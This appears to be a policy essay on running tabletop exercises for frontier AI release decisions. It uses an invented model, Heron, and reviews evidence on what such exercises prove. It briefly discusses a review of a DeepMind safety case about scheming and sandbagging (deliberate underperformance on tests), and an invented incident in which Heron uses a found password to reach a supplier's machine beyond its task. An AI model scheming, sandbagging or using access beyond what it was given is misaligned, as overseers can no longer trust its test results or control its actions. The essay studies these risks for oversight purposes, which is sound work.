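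*The Frontier Scenario*, a short story from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes a dispute over tests. It illustrates the group's own proposals with an invented developer, Unicorn AI. Federal testers have 30 days with Unicorn's new model. Unicorn's tests had placed the model just below a danger threshold, but the federal testers, using tools the company lacks, get further on hacking tasks and find that the model crosses it. The government's chief examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond. Unicorn agrees to test again with better elicitation and to add safeguards. Meanwhile, it stops using the model internally because its published safety framework requires this.

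The story shows a workable procedure, but its author decided that the company would give in. In a tabletop exercise, someone playing Unicorn's chief executive might refuse, or launch before the seven days were up.

### What six reviewers found by reading

A review of a published Google DeepMind safety case shows how much careful readers can find without an exercise. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four months of work for one person.

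DeepMind argues in its safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm through *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. To do so, the model would need to hide its actions as skillfully as the best humans can and have situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own position and surroundings. DeepMind tested for these abilities and concluded that the model did not have both.

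The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used this document when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. They also found no definition of "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The safety case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few researchers or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

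They also looked for cases of severe harm in which nobody had hidden anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty code. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold. Both cases suggest that a system with enough access could do great damage without any ability to conceal its actions. The safety case leaves out, among other things, whether Gemini had such access at Google.

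Barrett and colleagues judge that the test results moderately support the narrow claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly support the broader claim that it lacks these abilities in real use. DeepMind also had no proof that the model was not *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, on the tests.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe. This approach counteracts a developer's optimism but tends to produce a long list of faults. The reviewers also applied the standards of a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper. But they praised the document as unusually explicit and blamed most of its gaps on the state of the field.

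Officials do not have three months. But Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the safety case on grounds they discovered very early, and asked for the missing material. An official may be able to do the same in an afternoon, since asking what "severe harm" means takes no technical training.

### A launch in 72 hours

Everything in this exercise is invented except the legal powers. A developer called Millrace plans to release a frontier model, Heron, to paying customers at noon on Friday. Heron is very good at finding flaws in software. The national security adviser, played by the facilitator, calls a meeting at noon on Tuesday. The session lasts six hours, so each hour of play represents twelve hours of the crisis.

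The players sit in Washington, where the law makes the decision difficult. Each player sees only their own card, which describes their powers.

| Role | What this player can do | What this player cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce secretary | Require a licence before foreigners use Heron | Use export rules to stop Americans using it |
| Director of CAISI, the government's testing body | Test Heron if Millrace agrees | Block the launch |
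| Director of the NSA | Decide whether Heron falls under the voluntary testing framework | Make Millrace take part |
| Head of CISA | Warn hospitals and power companies | Make Millrace share its test results |
| Treasury secretary | Telephone Millrace's chief executive | Sign an export order |
| Chair of the Federal Trade Commission | Possibly pursue Millrace for breaking a public promise | Invent a promise that Millrace never made |
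| Government lawyer | Say which orders a court might uphold | Issue an order |
| Millrace's chief executive | Launch, wait or go to court | Ignore a valid export order |
| Millrace's chief engineer | Explain how to restrict or withdraw Heron | Commit the company |

No card names the person who decides, because American law doesn't clearly assign the decision to anyone. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that the process for reviewing models before release had operated without published criteria, fixed timelines or any legal basis beyond government pressure. Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or even say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* finds that the voluntary accord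 AI companies signed at the White House in September also leaves open when the government may intervene and with what tools. It does mention that the trade commission might punish a company that breaks its commitments, which is why the exercise includes the commission.

Players may also use informal pressure, as the White House did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer, according to press reports quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. If a player proposes this for Heron, the facilitator asks who will read the customer list and what would disqualify a customer.

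The exercise would run differently in other jurisdictions because officials' powers differ. In Brussels, a player from the European Commission could request a restriction under the AI Act. A British minister's card would list almost no powers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists statutory access to models, safety evidence before release and a power to stop among the gaps in the UK's arrangements. A longer session could include a Californian official, since California has its own frontier AI law and, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, its choices in implementing that law will matter well beyond the state.

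Millrace's invented safety case is two pages long, so everyone can read it in fifteen minutes. It has the four components that Buhl and colleagues require. Real developers are only beginning to write such documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats full safety cases as a goal and covers training rather than release.

| Component | Millrace's text, shortened |
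|---|---|
| Scope | Heron will run on Millrace's own computers for six months. Anyone with a paid account may use it. |
| Objective | The chance that Heron helps someone carry out a cyberattack costing over $1 billion is below 1% in that time. |
| Argument | (1) Such an attack requires a break-in to a well-defended network. (2) Heron completed a simulated break-in once in 20 runs. (3) An attacker using Heron will therefore fail 19 times out of 20. (4) Account checks will stop most of the rest. |
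| Evidence | A test report, a letter from outside testers and a description of the account checks. |

The flaw is in step 3. Millrace measured how often a single run succeeds, then treated the result as the share of attackers who succeed. An attacker whose first run fails can start another. If each run has a 5% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A reader can notice this without special knowledge of AI, but has to stop at the word "therefore" and check that the conclusion follows.

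The designers should have somebody else review the two pages beforehand. Six people found many faults in a document by a leading laboratory, so an invented case will probably contain several that nobody put there on purpose.

Three injects arrive during play:

- **Hour 24, disputed tests.** CAISI reports that its testers, using hacking tools, more detailed instructions and ten times as much computing time per run, completed the same break-in in 6 of 20 runs. Millrace replies that ordinary customers will have none of this.
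- **Hour 48, a request to launch.** Millrace's chief executive writes that a competitor is about to release a similar model. She asks for written confirmation that the government has no objection and offers to check the identity of anyone who wants to use Heron's hacking functions.
- **Hour 60, a minor incident.** A company testing Heron early had asked it to check one server. The model found a password there and used it to log in to a supplier's machine. Nobody lost any data, and a journalist has heard about it.

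After the second message, the group has to work out whether anyone can give the confirmation. Someone who remembers that Anthropic believed it had the government's agreement to release Fable 5 may refuse to sign anything. Refusing is also a decision, because Millrace can then launch without an answer.

The exercise includes the incident because it is vivid but has little to do with the dispute. It shows that Heron may exceed its instructions, while the tests concern how well Heron breaks into defended networks. Players who were ready to allow the launch at hour 59 but want to stop it at hour 61 should be able to say which of their beliefs changed.

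At hour 72 the group records its decision on a form. It can allow the launch, allow it with conditions, delay it or restrict it. It must also name the person who signs, the law that person relies on and the evidence that would reverse the decision. The form's approach to conditions comes from *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an American approval agency. Under that proposal, a "model deployment card" would list the conditions of use, and any other use would be illegal. The card could include monitoring and shutdown procedures. If reviewers could not verify that a model met a requirement, the developer could ask to change the model or the setting in which it would run. Heron's players can therefore ask Millrace what it would change instead of refusing the launch.

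### One success in 20 runs, or six

Millrace's success rate is 5% and CAISI's is 30%, but both figures are rough because there were so few runs. A *95% confidence interval* gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. The usual exact method sets the lower end at the true rate that would produce a result at least as high as the observed one 2.5% of the time, and the upper end at the true rate that would produce a result at least as low 2.5% of the time.

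| | Millrace | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 1 in 20 | 6 in 20 |
| Success rate | 5% | 30% |
| 95% interval | 0.1% to 25% | 12% to 54% |
| Chance of at least one success in 20 further runs | 64% | 99.9% |
| The same, across the interval | 2.5% to 99.7% | 92% to almost 100% |

The intervals overlap between 12% and 25%, so a player might suggest that luck explains the difference. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both series had the same success rate, taking the total of seven successes in 40 runs as given. Of the 18,643,560 ways to distribute seven successes over 40 runs, 852,720 (4.6%) put no more than one in Millrace's half. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the *p-value*, the chance of a difference at least this large in either direction, is about 0.09.

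Many scientists call a result significant if this value is below 0.05, so Millrace could say that the difference is not significant. But CAISI's statistician could reply that more elicitation should only raise the success rate, test for an increase alone, and report 0.046. Officials could then hear two experts disagree about whether the same 40 runs show a significant difference.

It would be a mistake to spend the afternoon on this. The test checks whether the two series could have the same success rate, but there is little reason to expect that, because the testers gave Heron different tools, instructions and computing time. If both sides tripled their runs and got 3 in 60 and 18 in 60, the p-value would fall to 0.0005. The players would then be sure that CAISI's setup works better, but they still would not know which setup resembles what a criminal would use.

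The weight each result deserves depends on the answer to that question. Millrace's figure applies to a customer who types a request and gives up, while CAISI's applies to someone with hacking tools and money for computing time. Millrace promises in the safety case that Heron will not help *anyone* cause a billion-dollar attack, so the second person matters more. Millrace would have a better argument if its account checks stopped such a person from attaching outside tools or buying that much computing time. The chief engineer can tell the players whether the checks do this.

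There is good evidence that elicitation makes a large difference. The AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on agents' computing resources changes their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. In an older post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute says its testers were still far from being able to claim that they came near what a well-motivated attacker could achieve. CAISI's six successes may therefore also be an underestimate.

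Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers develop their tools and prompts on tasks they later use for the test, the result partly reflects practice on those tasks, so the institute uses separate tasks for development and testing. An official can ask CAISI's director whether his team did the same. If the team refined its prompts on the network that Heron then attacked, 30% may be too high for an unfamiliar network.

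The best use of the remaining time is for each side to repeat the other's test. If CAISI gets about one success in 20 with Millrace's setup, and Millrace gets about six in 20 with CAISI's, differences in elicitation explain most of the dispute and neither side made a mistake. If Millrace cannot reproduce CAISI's result, the two sides have to compare their records. Testers could probably finish within the 72 hours if they run many attempts at once.

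New tests would take too long. In an early account from its first year of testing, the institute expected quick automated tests to take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and the most thorough tests to take several weeks. Testers may work faster now, but if players order "a full independent evaluation by Friday", CAISI's director should have to tell them what it would leave out.

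### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose the commerce secretary proposes a four-week delay so that CAISI can test properly. A simple rule is to delay if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *D*

Here *p* is the chance that releasing Heron on Friday leads to a serious attack during those four weeks (unrelated to the p-value above), *r* is the share of this danger that waiting averts, *L* is the loss from such an attack, and *D* is the cost of the delay. The staff's invented estimates are $4 billion for *L*, $40 million for *D* ($10 million a week in lost business and benefits to users), and 0.5 for *r*, because some attackers would use another model instead. Delay is then worthwhile if *p* is above 40 ÷ (0.5 × 4,000), or 2%.

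Neither test measures *p*. To calculate it, the players also need to estimate how likely anyone is to attempt a break-in and how much damage a successful one would do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable criminal group uses Heron against a major target in the four weeks, that the group can make 20 attempts, and that a quarter of successful break-ins lead to the $4 billion loss. With Millrace's success rate, *p* is 10% × 64% × 25%, or 1.6%. With CAISI's, it is 2.5%. The rule therefore favours launching if the players use Millrace's figure and waiting if they use CAISI's.

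The test dispute matters only if the chance of a criminal attempt is between 8% and 12.5%. Below that range, *p* is under 2% even with CAISI's figure, and above it, *p* is over 2% even with Millrace's. Testing Heron can't reveal that chance. The players would have to ask the FBI or an intelligence agency, and they should notice that neither has a seat in this exercise.

Officials would also disagree about the other quantities, partly because of the offices they hold.

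| Player's view | Changed estimate | Delay if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimate | None | 2% |
| Commerce secretary: customers will move to the competitor for good | *D* = $120 million | 6% |
| CAISI director: most attackers can use another model | *r* = 0.1 | 10% |
| Head of CISA: an attack could shut down hospitals in several states | *L* = $10 billion | 0.8% |
| NSA director: no other model is as good at this | *r* = 0.9 | 1.1% |

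On these estimates, the commerce secretary and the CAISI director would launch even if CAISI's tests are right, and the other two officials would wait even if Millrace's tests are right. The choice depends on the tests only under the staff's estimate. An argument that sounds technical may therefore be mostly about hospitals and market share, and officials can discover this within minutes by writing down the four quantities.

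The formula counts only harm during the four weeks. If CAISI finds a weakness in that time and Millrace repairs it, the delay also prevents attacks in the following months, so its value is higher than the formula's result. If nothing changes and Heron goes on sale in November instead of October, the delay has mostly postponed the danger. Before voting for a delay, the players should say what they expect somebody to find out or repair.

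It also treats delay and launch as the only options. Suppose that limiting Heron's hacking functions to customers whose identity Millrace has checked would cost $10 million and avert 40% of the danger. At a *p* of 2.5%, the restriction would avert $40 million of harm, for a net benefit of $30 million, compared with $10 million for the delay. The delay is better only if *p* is above 7.5%. A group that debates only whether to delay could miss this cheaper measure, which Millrace offers in its letter.

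A single number leaves out several other considerations. A delay would hurt Millrace's shareholders and customers, while an attack would hurt patients in a hospital that lost its computers. A delay would also leave companies that want to use Heron to find flaws in their own systems exposed for longer. If Millrace planned to publish the weights, a four-week delay would be the last chance to correct anything. Even people who agree on every estimate may disagree about whether to pay $40 million to avoid a rare disaster.

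The rule would also fit badly with some proposed laws. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The risk would have to be imminent and, on the figures in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, about as large as under the FRONTIER Act. A $4 billion cyberattack is large enough, but a judge might well decide that a 2.5% chance of one is not imminent. The organisers could run the exercise again under the draft's rules. If the second group also favoured a delay, it would have to persuade Millrace to wait because it could not order the company to do so.

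### What the observers record

The organisers have to decide beforehand what they want to measure. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley quotes the security researcher Brian Donohue, who says that people without a clear aim end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". The same article describes a white paper that recommends setting success criteria in advance, such as response time and whether staff escalate a problem to the right people. Two observers at the Heron exercise keep separate records of four things and compare them afterwards.

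Observers time how long the players take to identify the decision-maker. Timing starts when the facilitator hands out the safety case and stops when the players agree on one office and the person playing it accepts the job. Observers record minutes of play, because converting to scenario time at twelve to one would make a half-hour argument look like six hours. They also note whether the lawyer thinks the group chose correctly, since a group can agree in two minutes on someone who has no power to act. In a later run, the facilitator might announce that the commerce secretary is on a plane. A consultant in Hurley's article uses a similar complication, a chief information officer stuck in an elevator.

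Observers write down each question that nobody in the room can answer, in the player's own words, and sort the questions after the session. Some will have answers in the annexes that the players didn't find. Others could have been answered by someone who was not invited, such as an FBI analyst who follows criminal groups. The rest have no answer yet, and only these show a gap in the technical evidence.

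The record shows who noticed the planted flaw, when, and whether it affected the decision. For example, a player may mention at hour 10 that attackers can try again, and the group may then forget it. Other flaws count if an outside reviewer later agrees that they are real. Each player reads the two pages alone and hands in a list of doubts before anyone speaks, an order that Barrett and colleagues recommend to avoid groupthink. The lists also show which flaws players found just by reading, but comparing these with the flaws found later would mean little without a proper experiment.

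Players write down a provisional decision and one reason for it at hours 12, 36 and 72. If the treasury secretary switches from "allow" to "delay" after the minor incident but still gives the test results as her reason, observers can see that her decision changed while her stated reason did not. They could not see this from the final form alone. Officials may write only what they would be happy to see in a newspaper, so the organisers should promise not to attach names to the answers.

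The exercise has no pass mark. A group that finds the flaw and lets Heron launch with identity checks may have made a better decision than a group that misses the flaw and orders a delay.

### From results to written triggers

After the session, the organisers will have notes such as "nobody knew who could order a second test". To be useful in a real dispute, a note has to become an instruction to somebody. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes keeping such instructions in a *Scenario Response Registry*. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies should use it to tell one another in advance what they would do in a given situation, and why.

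A public authority would run the registry, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Each organisation would file an "if-then" plan stating the threshold that triggers action, the action, and the resources it has set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and cases where two organisations each expect the other to act. The scenarios could be shared widely while access to the plans stays restricted.

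Heron's exercise might produce the following entries, which are again invented.

| If | Then | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| The lower end of the government's 95% interval is above the developer's reported success rate | Each side repeats the other's test within 48 hours | CAISI reserves four testers and the computing time; the developer names an engineer who can be reached at night |
| The swap is unfinished at the planned launch | The developer opens the disputed functions only to customers it has checked | Staff to check 500 customers a day |
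| A developer asks whether the government objects to a launch | The Commerce Department replies within 24 hours and names the official responsible | A duty officer and a deputy |
| The Commerce Department restricts a model | The order states which test result would end the restriction | A list of tests agreed with CAISI |

The first trigger would have applied to Heron, because the lower end of CAISI's interval, 12%, is above the 5% that Millrace reported. Applying this trigger doesn't require agreement on whether the difference is significant. But a developer could avoid it by keeping the model away from government testers, so the registry would also need an entry for a launch without any government result.

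Precise thresholds would help, because in experiments that Mengesha cites, players invested much less in preventing a disaster when they did not know where the danger point was. Governments can publish some thresholds while keeping other information secret. De Mooy points out that American export rules long stated openly which encryption key lengths required a review, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

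Companies have an incentive to keep their plans vague because a written trigger limits what they can do when a competitor launches. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. A company could also deposit a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Millrace would then weigh losing the bond against the $10 million a week that a delay costs, so a small bond would change little.

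Mengesha thinks the registry could fail in several ways. Its scenarios might be too narrow, or so broad that nobody can prepare for them. Companies or agencies might influence the choice of scenarios to suit themselves. Organisations might file impressive plans that they cannot carry out, which could give everyone a false sense of security. Recording a gap also does not ensure that anyone fixes it, as the British authorities found with Northern Rock.

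For these reasons, Mengesha thinks even the smallest useful version would include regular tabletop exercises, along with a set of scenarios, organisations willing to file plans and a body to review them. Participants in the next Heron exercise would have the filed plans from the start. When the test dispute arises at hour 24, the facilitator could ask Millrace's chief executive to phone the engineer named in her company's plan, to check who answers.

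## How much the results of an exercise can prove

Researchers have argued for more than sixty years about what crisis games prove. In 1964 Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones exchanged a series of drafts at RAND about the method's strengths and weaknesses. According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished the exchange in 1991 because he felt that the issues were still relevant. They also apply to AI exercises. An after-action report may claim that an exercise revealed a gap in a government's preparations, trained its participants, or showed what a government would do, and these claims need very different evidence.

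| Claim | Example from the Heron exercise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise revealed a gap | Nobody can confirm in writing that the government has no objection to a launch | Someone checks the law and asks the agencies, and the gap is really there |
| It trained the players | The commerce secretary now knows that export rules don't let her stop Americans using Heron | Tests of the same officials before the exercise and months later, compared with officials who did not play |
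| It predicts a decision | The government would restrict Heron's hacking functions and not delay the launch | Forecasts written down in advance, compared with many real decisions and with guesses made without a game |

One run can be enough to reveal a gap. If players say that nobody has a list of the robots in use across the country, an official can ask the Department of Homeland Security, and the answer does not depend on who the players were. None of the published AI exercises had a comparison group that only read the material, so they do not show whether reading alone would have revealed the same gaps.

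### Few runs, stand-ins and no real danger

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times, which is very little evidence of how common a reaction is. If all four groups ask for the same thing, the exact method used for Heron's test results puts the true share of groups that would ask for it anywhere between 40% and 100%. If only one group in four raises a point, as happened with the compromised phone networks, the range is 0.6% to 81%.

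The best defence of small exercises is that they can find gaps without a representative sample of groups. If each group independently has a 30% chance of noticing a certain gap, the chance that at least one group notices it is 76% with four groups and 97% with ten. Four groups would still all miss it 24% of the time, so a report of no gaps is weak evidence that none exist.

Most participants in RAND's four runs were analysts. An analyst playing the commerce secretary can discover that the file names no decision-maker, but her confusion about export law does not show whether the real secretary is confused. She may still behave more like an official than expected, because a role changes how people read evidence. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes an experiment in which people read identical papers about a legal dispute. Those who expected to represent the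 complainant gave different estimates of a fair judgment from those who expected to represent the defendant. In another experiment, people given the same numbers made different forecasts depending on whether their title was cost analyst or sales analyst.

A role card has a limited effect on how someone plays a role. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed in their games that even American players had trouble switching quickly from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

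The players also risk nothing. According to a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, games give players a strong bias towards action that is absent in real life. A minister can often put off a decision for a few days, but a player who proposes this defeats the purpose of the exercise. Exercises may therefore overstate how readily officials would restrict a model. RAND researchers were already comparing the escalation of violence in games with that in real crises when Averch and Lavin (1964) wrote *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*.

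The usual reply is that the alternatives are worse. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2021) recommends games for studying rare events, which researchers can hardly observe, and stresses their *ecological validity*, meaning how closely a study's setting resembles the real one. A questionnaire has no real stakes either, and it resembles a cabinet meeting much less than a game does. Some findings also don't depend on whether players feel the fear of a real crisis. For example, an exercise can reveal that the government has no weekend phone number for a developer.

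### What the organisers contribute to the result

The result of an exercise can come from assumptions built into its scenario. In the 1950s, two RAND divisions each built a Cold War game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. An air force officer who saw only one of these games could have drawn the opposite lesson from a colleague who saw only the other. Designers can reasonably answer that an exercise has to assume some events in order to study how people respond, but then they should not present those events as findings. A result is more convincing if it recurs when the scenario changes. War on the Rocks describes 1960s American games about Vietnam whose findings stayed remarkably consistent although the players, the context and the design changed. Even the first, under President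 Kennedy, pointed to a long war of attrition.

Facilitators directly influence what players discuss. If the facilitator asks who has the authority to order a shutdown, the players will discuss authority, and the notes will list it as a concern. But the chair of a real meeting asks such questions too, and learning that nobody knows the answer is informative whoever asked. The organisers could log every prompt and count separately the issues that players raised before anyone asked.

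Most hosts also interpret their own notes. The lessons from the 43 Intelligence Rising games come from the game's three lead facilitators, who are experienced but hardly neutral. It helps that an independent specialist questioned them. They report that running the games made them much more worried about an AI race. They may have learned something true about races, or the worry may have come from spending almost 200 hours with a game about one. Excluding hosts makes little sense, because they understand remarks that an outsider would misread. But a second person who doesn't know what the hosts expect could classify the same notes, and the report could state how often the two classifications agreed.

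RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, which was sensible for finding gaps because it allowed confusing briefing material to be fixed. But if a later group reacts differently, the cause may be the different players or the new wording. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by deliberately changing one thing. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND game built so that researchers could record the play, alter a key variable and run it again.

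In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They randomly varied the stated accuracy of a new AI-enabled weapon, its crew's level of training, and whether China escalated or kept the status quo. Of these, only China's posture had a detectable effect on the teams' choices. An exercise with four committees playing slightly different games could not have separated the effects of these factors.

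### What health agencies measured

Public health researchers have the most experience evaluating tabletop exercises, and their results are sobering. In *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007) report on 31 exercises with American health departments between 2003 and 2006, which they judged by the participants' own assessments, after-action reports and evaluation forms.

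The methods have not improved much since then. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence on how to design a good exercise and found 15 usable studies. Ten of them evaluated a single exercise, mostly through participant surveys and the reflections of the people who had built it. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria, and many did not make the researchers' role clear. The review excluded studies that reported only an exercise's results, so it cannot settle whether exercises work. An earlier review by Skryabina and colleagues examined the benefits of exercises and found very little published evidence of lasting effects.

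Most of the available numbers are opinions. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that an exercise had left them better prepared, but nobody tested whether it had. Opinions also differ on how well exercises expose gaps, which is the benefit that matters most here. Skryabina and colleagues found that studies most often credited exercises with exposing gaps in plans and procedures and with letting organisations share lessons. But in *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, participants in Asia, the Middle East and Africa gave their exercises the lowest rating for identifying key gaps. Both findings can be true, because an organiser who looks for gaps will always list some, and the participants may know of worse ones.

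A real emergency occasionally provides a better test. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* mentions an outbreak that began right after a training programme. The professionals involved said they had managed it well because the team had got to know each other in training. This supports the idea behind CISA's exercise, that people find it easier to call someone they have met. But this is the participants' own explanation, and nobody knows how the team would have done without the training.

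A government could test quite cheaply whether AI exercises teach officials anything. It could ask 40 officials who has the power to order a model off the market and under which law, put half of them through an exercise, and ask all 40 again six months later. One study in the review by Chambers and colleagues followed its participants for six months, but it used surveys and had no comparison group.

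### Whether players predict real decisions

The evidence on prediction is better than one might expect, though it comes almost entirely from two researchers who favour role-play. Green took six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' strike and a dispute over pay in American football. Some people read a description and predicted the outcome, game theorists did the same using whatever methods they liked, and other people acted out the roles. He compared their answers with what had happened. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, extended the work to eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, asked people to imagine themselves in each party's position without acting out the roles.

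| Study | Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, six conflicts | Unaided judgment | 207 | 28% |
| | Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| | Role-play | 158 | 64% |
| Green, eight conflicts | Unaided judgment, by students | 357 | 32% |
| | Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| | Role-play | 105 | 62% |
| Green and Armstrong, nine conflicts | Thinking about the roles, by naval postgraduates | 101 | 31% |
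| | Thinking about the roles, by second-year students | 107 | 33% |
| | Acting the roles in groups | Not stated in the abstract | 60% |

Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time in the last study. Armstrong (2002) argued in *Assessing Game Theory* that the design of Green's original comparison favoured the game theorists, and that role-play's true advantage was therefore probably larger.

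Green and Armstrong's result is the closest this literature comes to comparing reading with playing. The naval postgraduates, whom they counted as experts, did no better than students when both only thought about the roles. Groups who acted out the roles did almost twice as well. Part of that gain may come from having several people in a room, which the participants who only thought about the roles did not have. Green and Armstrong also measured whether forecasts were correct, not whether participants found gaps in a file.

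Green's 60% accuracy rate cannot be assumed to apply to RAND's committees as predictors of American policy, because his players faced an opponent who wanted something else, whereas RAND's principals all advised the same president. His results give more support to an exercise like Heron's, in which someone plays the developer's chief executive and can refuse, although about four in ten of his forecasts were still wrong.

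A correct forecast is also useless if nobody believes it. Green describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out how rival generators would behave in a new market. They ignored the result because it sharply contradicted their beliefs about the market. A manager later said that the exercise had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

### AI players as a source of more runs

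A 2026 War on the Rocks essay argues that wargamers should work more like other scientists. Most of the supposedly analytic games it reviews had too few runs, no proper baseline and no adequate statistics. Meeting these standards with human players would be too expensive even for a well-funded programme. AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours, and researchers can control exactly what information each player has.

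The paper's own trial shows the difficulty. AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They avoided war in the first version, and again in a second version in which one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, Red was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. Because each version was run only a few times, the paper does not claim to explain why its results differ from those of other researchers.

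Kenneth Payne of King's College London, one of those researchers, ran 21 nuclear crisis games with three models over 329 turns (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models when the scenario had no deadline and a third of them when it had one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Each model played only twelve games against its rivals, and the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. But if a deadline has anything like this effect, an AI version of the Heron exercise could produce different results depending on whether the launch was set for Friday or had no date.

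The language used in an exercise can also affect a model's decisions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same single decision, 30 times per version, about whether a nuclear-armed country should strike one that could not strike back. When neither country was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. When Sonnet's side was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs. Adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English, which no organiser of a human exercise would expect to matter, raised that figure to 93%.

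Repetition does not remove a bias of this kind. The War on the Rocks article compares it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Using several models helps to reveal differences between them, but all of them could lean the same way, so researchers still need human results for comparison. In the comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chose 16 of 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 only 10 and GPT-4o only 9, so the more capable models were not better stand-ins. A thousand runs may also contain little more variety than ten, because models become more deterministic as they grow more capable, according to the review of earlier research in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026).

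Simulated personalities are another weak point. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference between teams of "pacifists" and teams of "aggressive sociopaths", and the simulated discussions were implausibly harmonious. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) likewise reports that Claude stayed cooperative when instructed to be selfish. Hogan and Brennen did find an effect in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), where armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs between two "doves", 4 between a dove and a "hawk", and 14 between two hawks. But their doves had the goal of avoiding war at all costs, which is closer to an order than a personality. This fits the War on the Rocks trial, where the players became dangerous when their objective changed.

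AI players are more reliable on the text of a law than on what real officials know and do. An AI player in the role of the Dutch interior minister can read the EU's AI Act and correctly state that only the Commission can use it to have a frontier model withdrawn. It cannot show whether the actual minister knows this, whether her staff have a phone number for the AI Office, or whether anyone there answers on a Saturday. Before June 2026, no AI player could have worked out that the officials who tested Claude Fable 5 were not in touch with the Treasury secretary, unless someone who already knew had put it in the briefing. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends AI players for generating hypotheses and testing theories, but warns against using them as a substitute for research on people.

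AI players could be useful for preparing an exercise. Hogan and Brennen had one work through a tabletop about an AI incident in under a minute, while a small group of people may need twenty minutes or more. Heron's designers could have several models read the safety case a hundred times each to look for ambiguous sentences before they ask a cabinet secretary to set aside six hours.

### An experiment to compare reading with playing

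The missing experiment needs a file with known gaps and two sets of teams, one that only reads the file and one that also plays the exercise. Each team has six officials and is assigned to a set at random. Every team receives the whole Heron file, including all the role cards, and has four hours. The reading teams study and discuss the file, then list every gap they have found. The playing teams read for an hour, play for two and a half, and spend the last half hour listing gaps. Both sets get the same total time because extra hours could otherwise explain any difference in their results.

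The designers plant the gaps beforehand. These are invented examples, with a guess about who would find each more easily.

| Planted gap | Where it is in the file | Who probably finds it more easily |
|---|---|---|
| The safety case treats one failed run as a failed attacker | Step 3 of the argument | Readers |
| The draft order does not say what would end it | The order itself | Readers |
| The CISA and FBI plans each assume that the other will warn hospitals | Two separate plans | Players |
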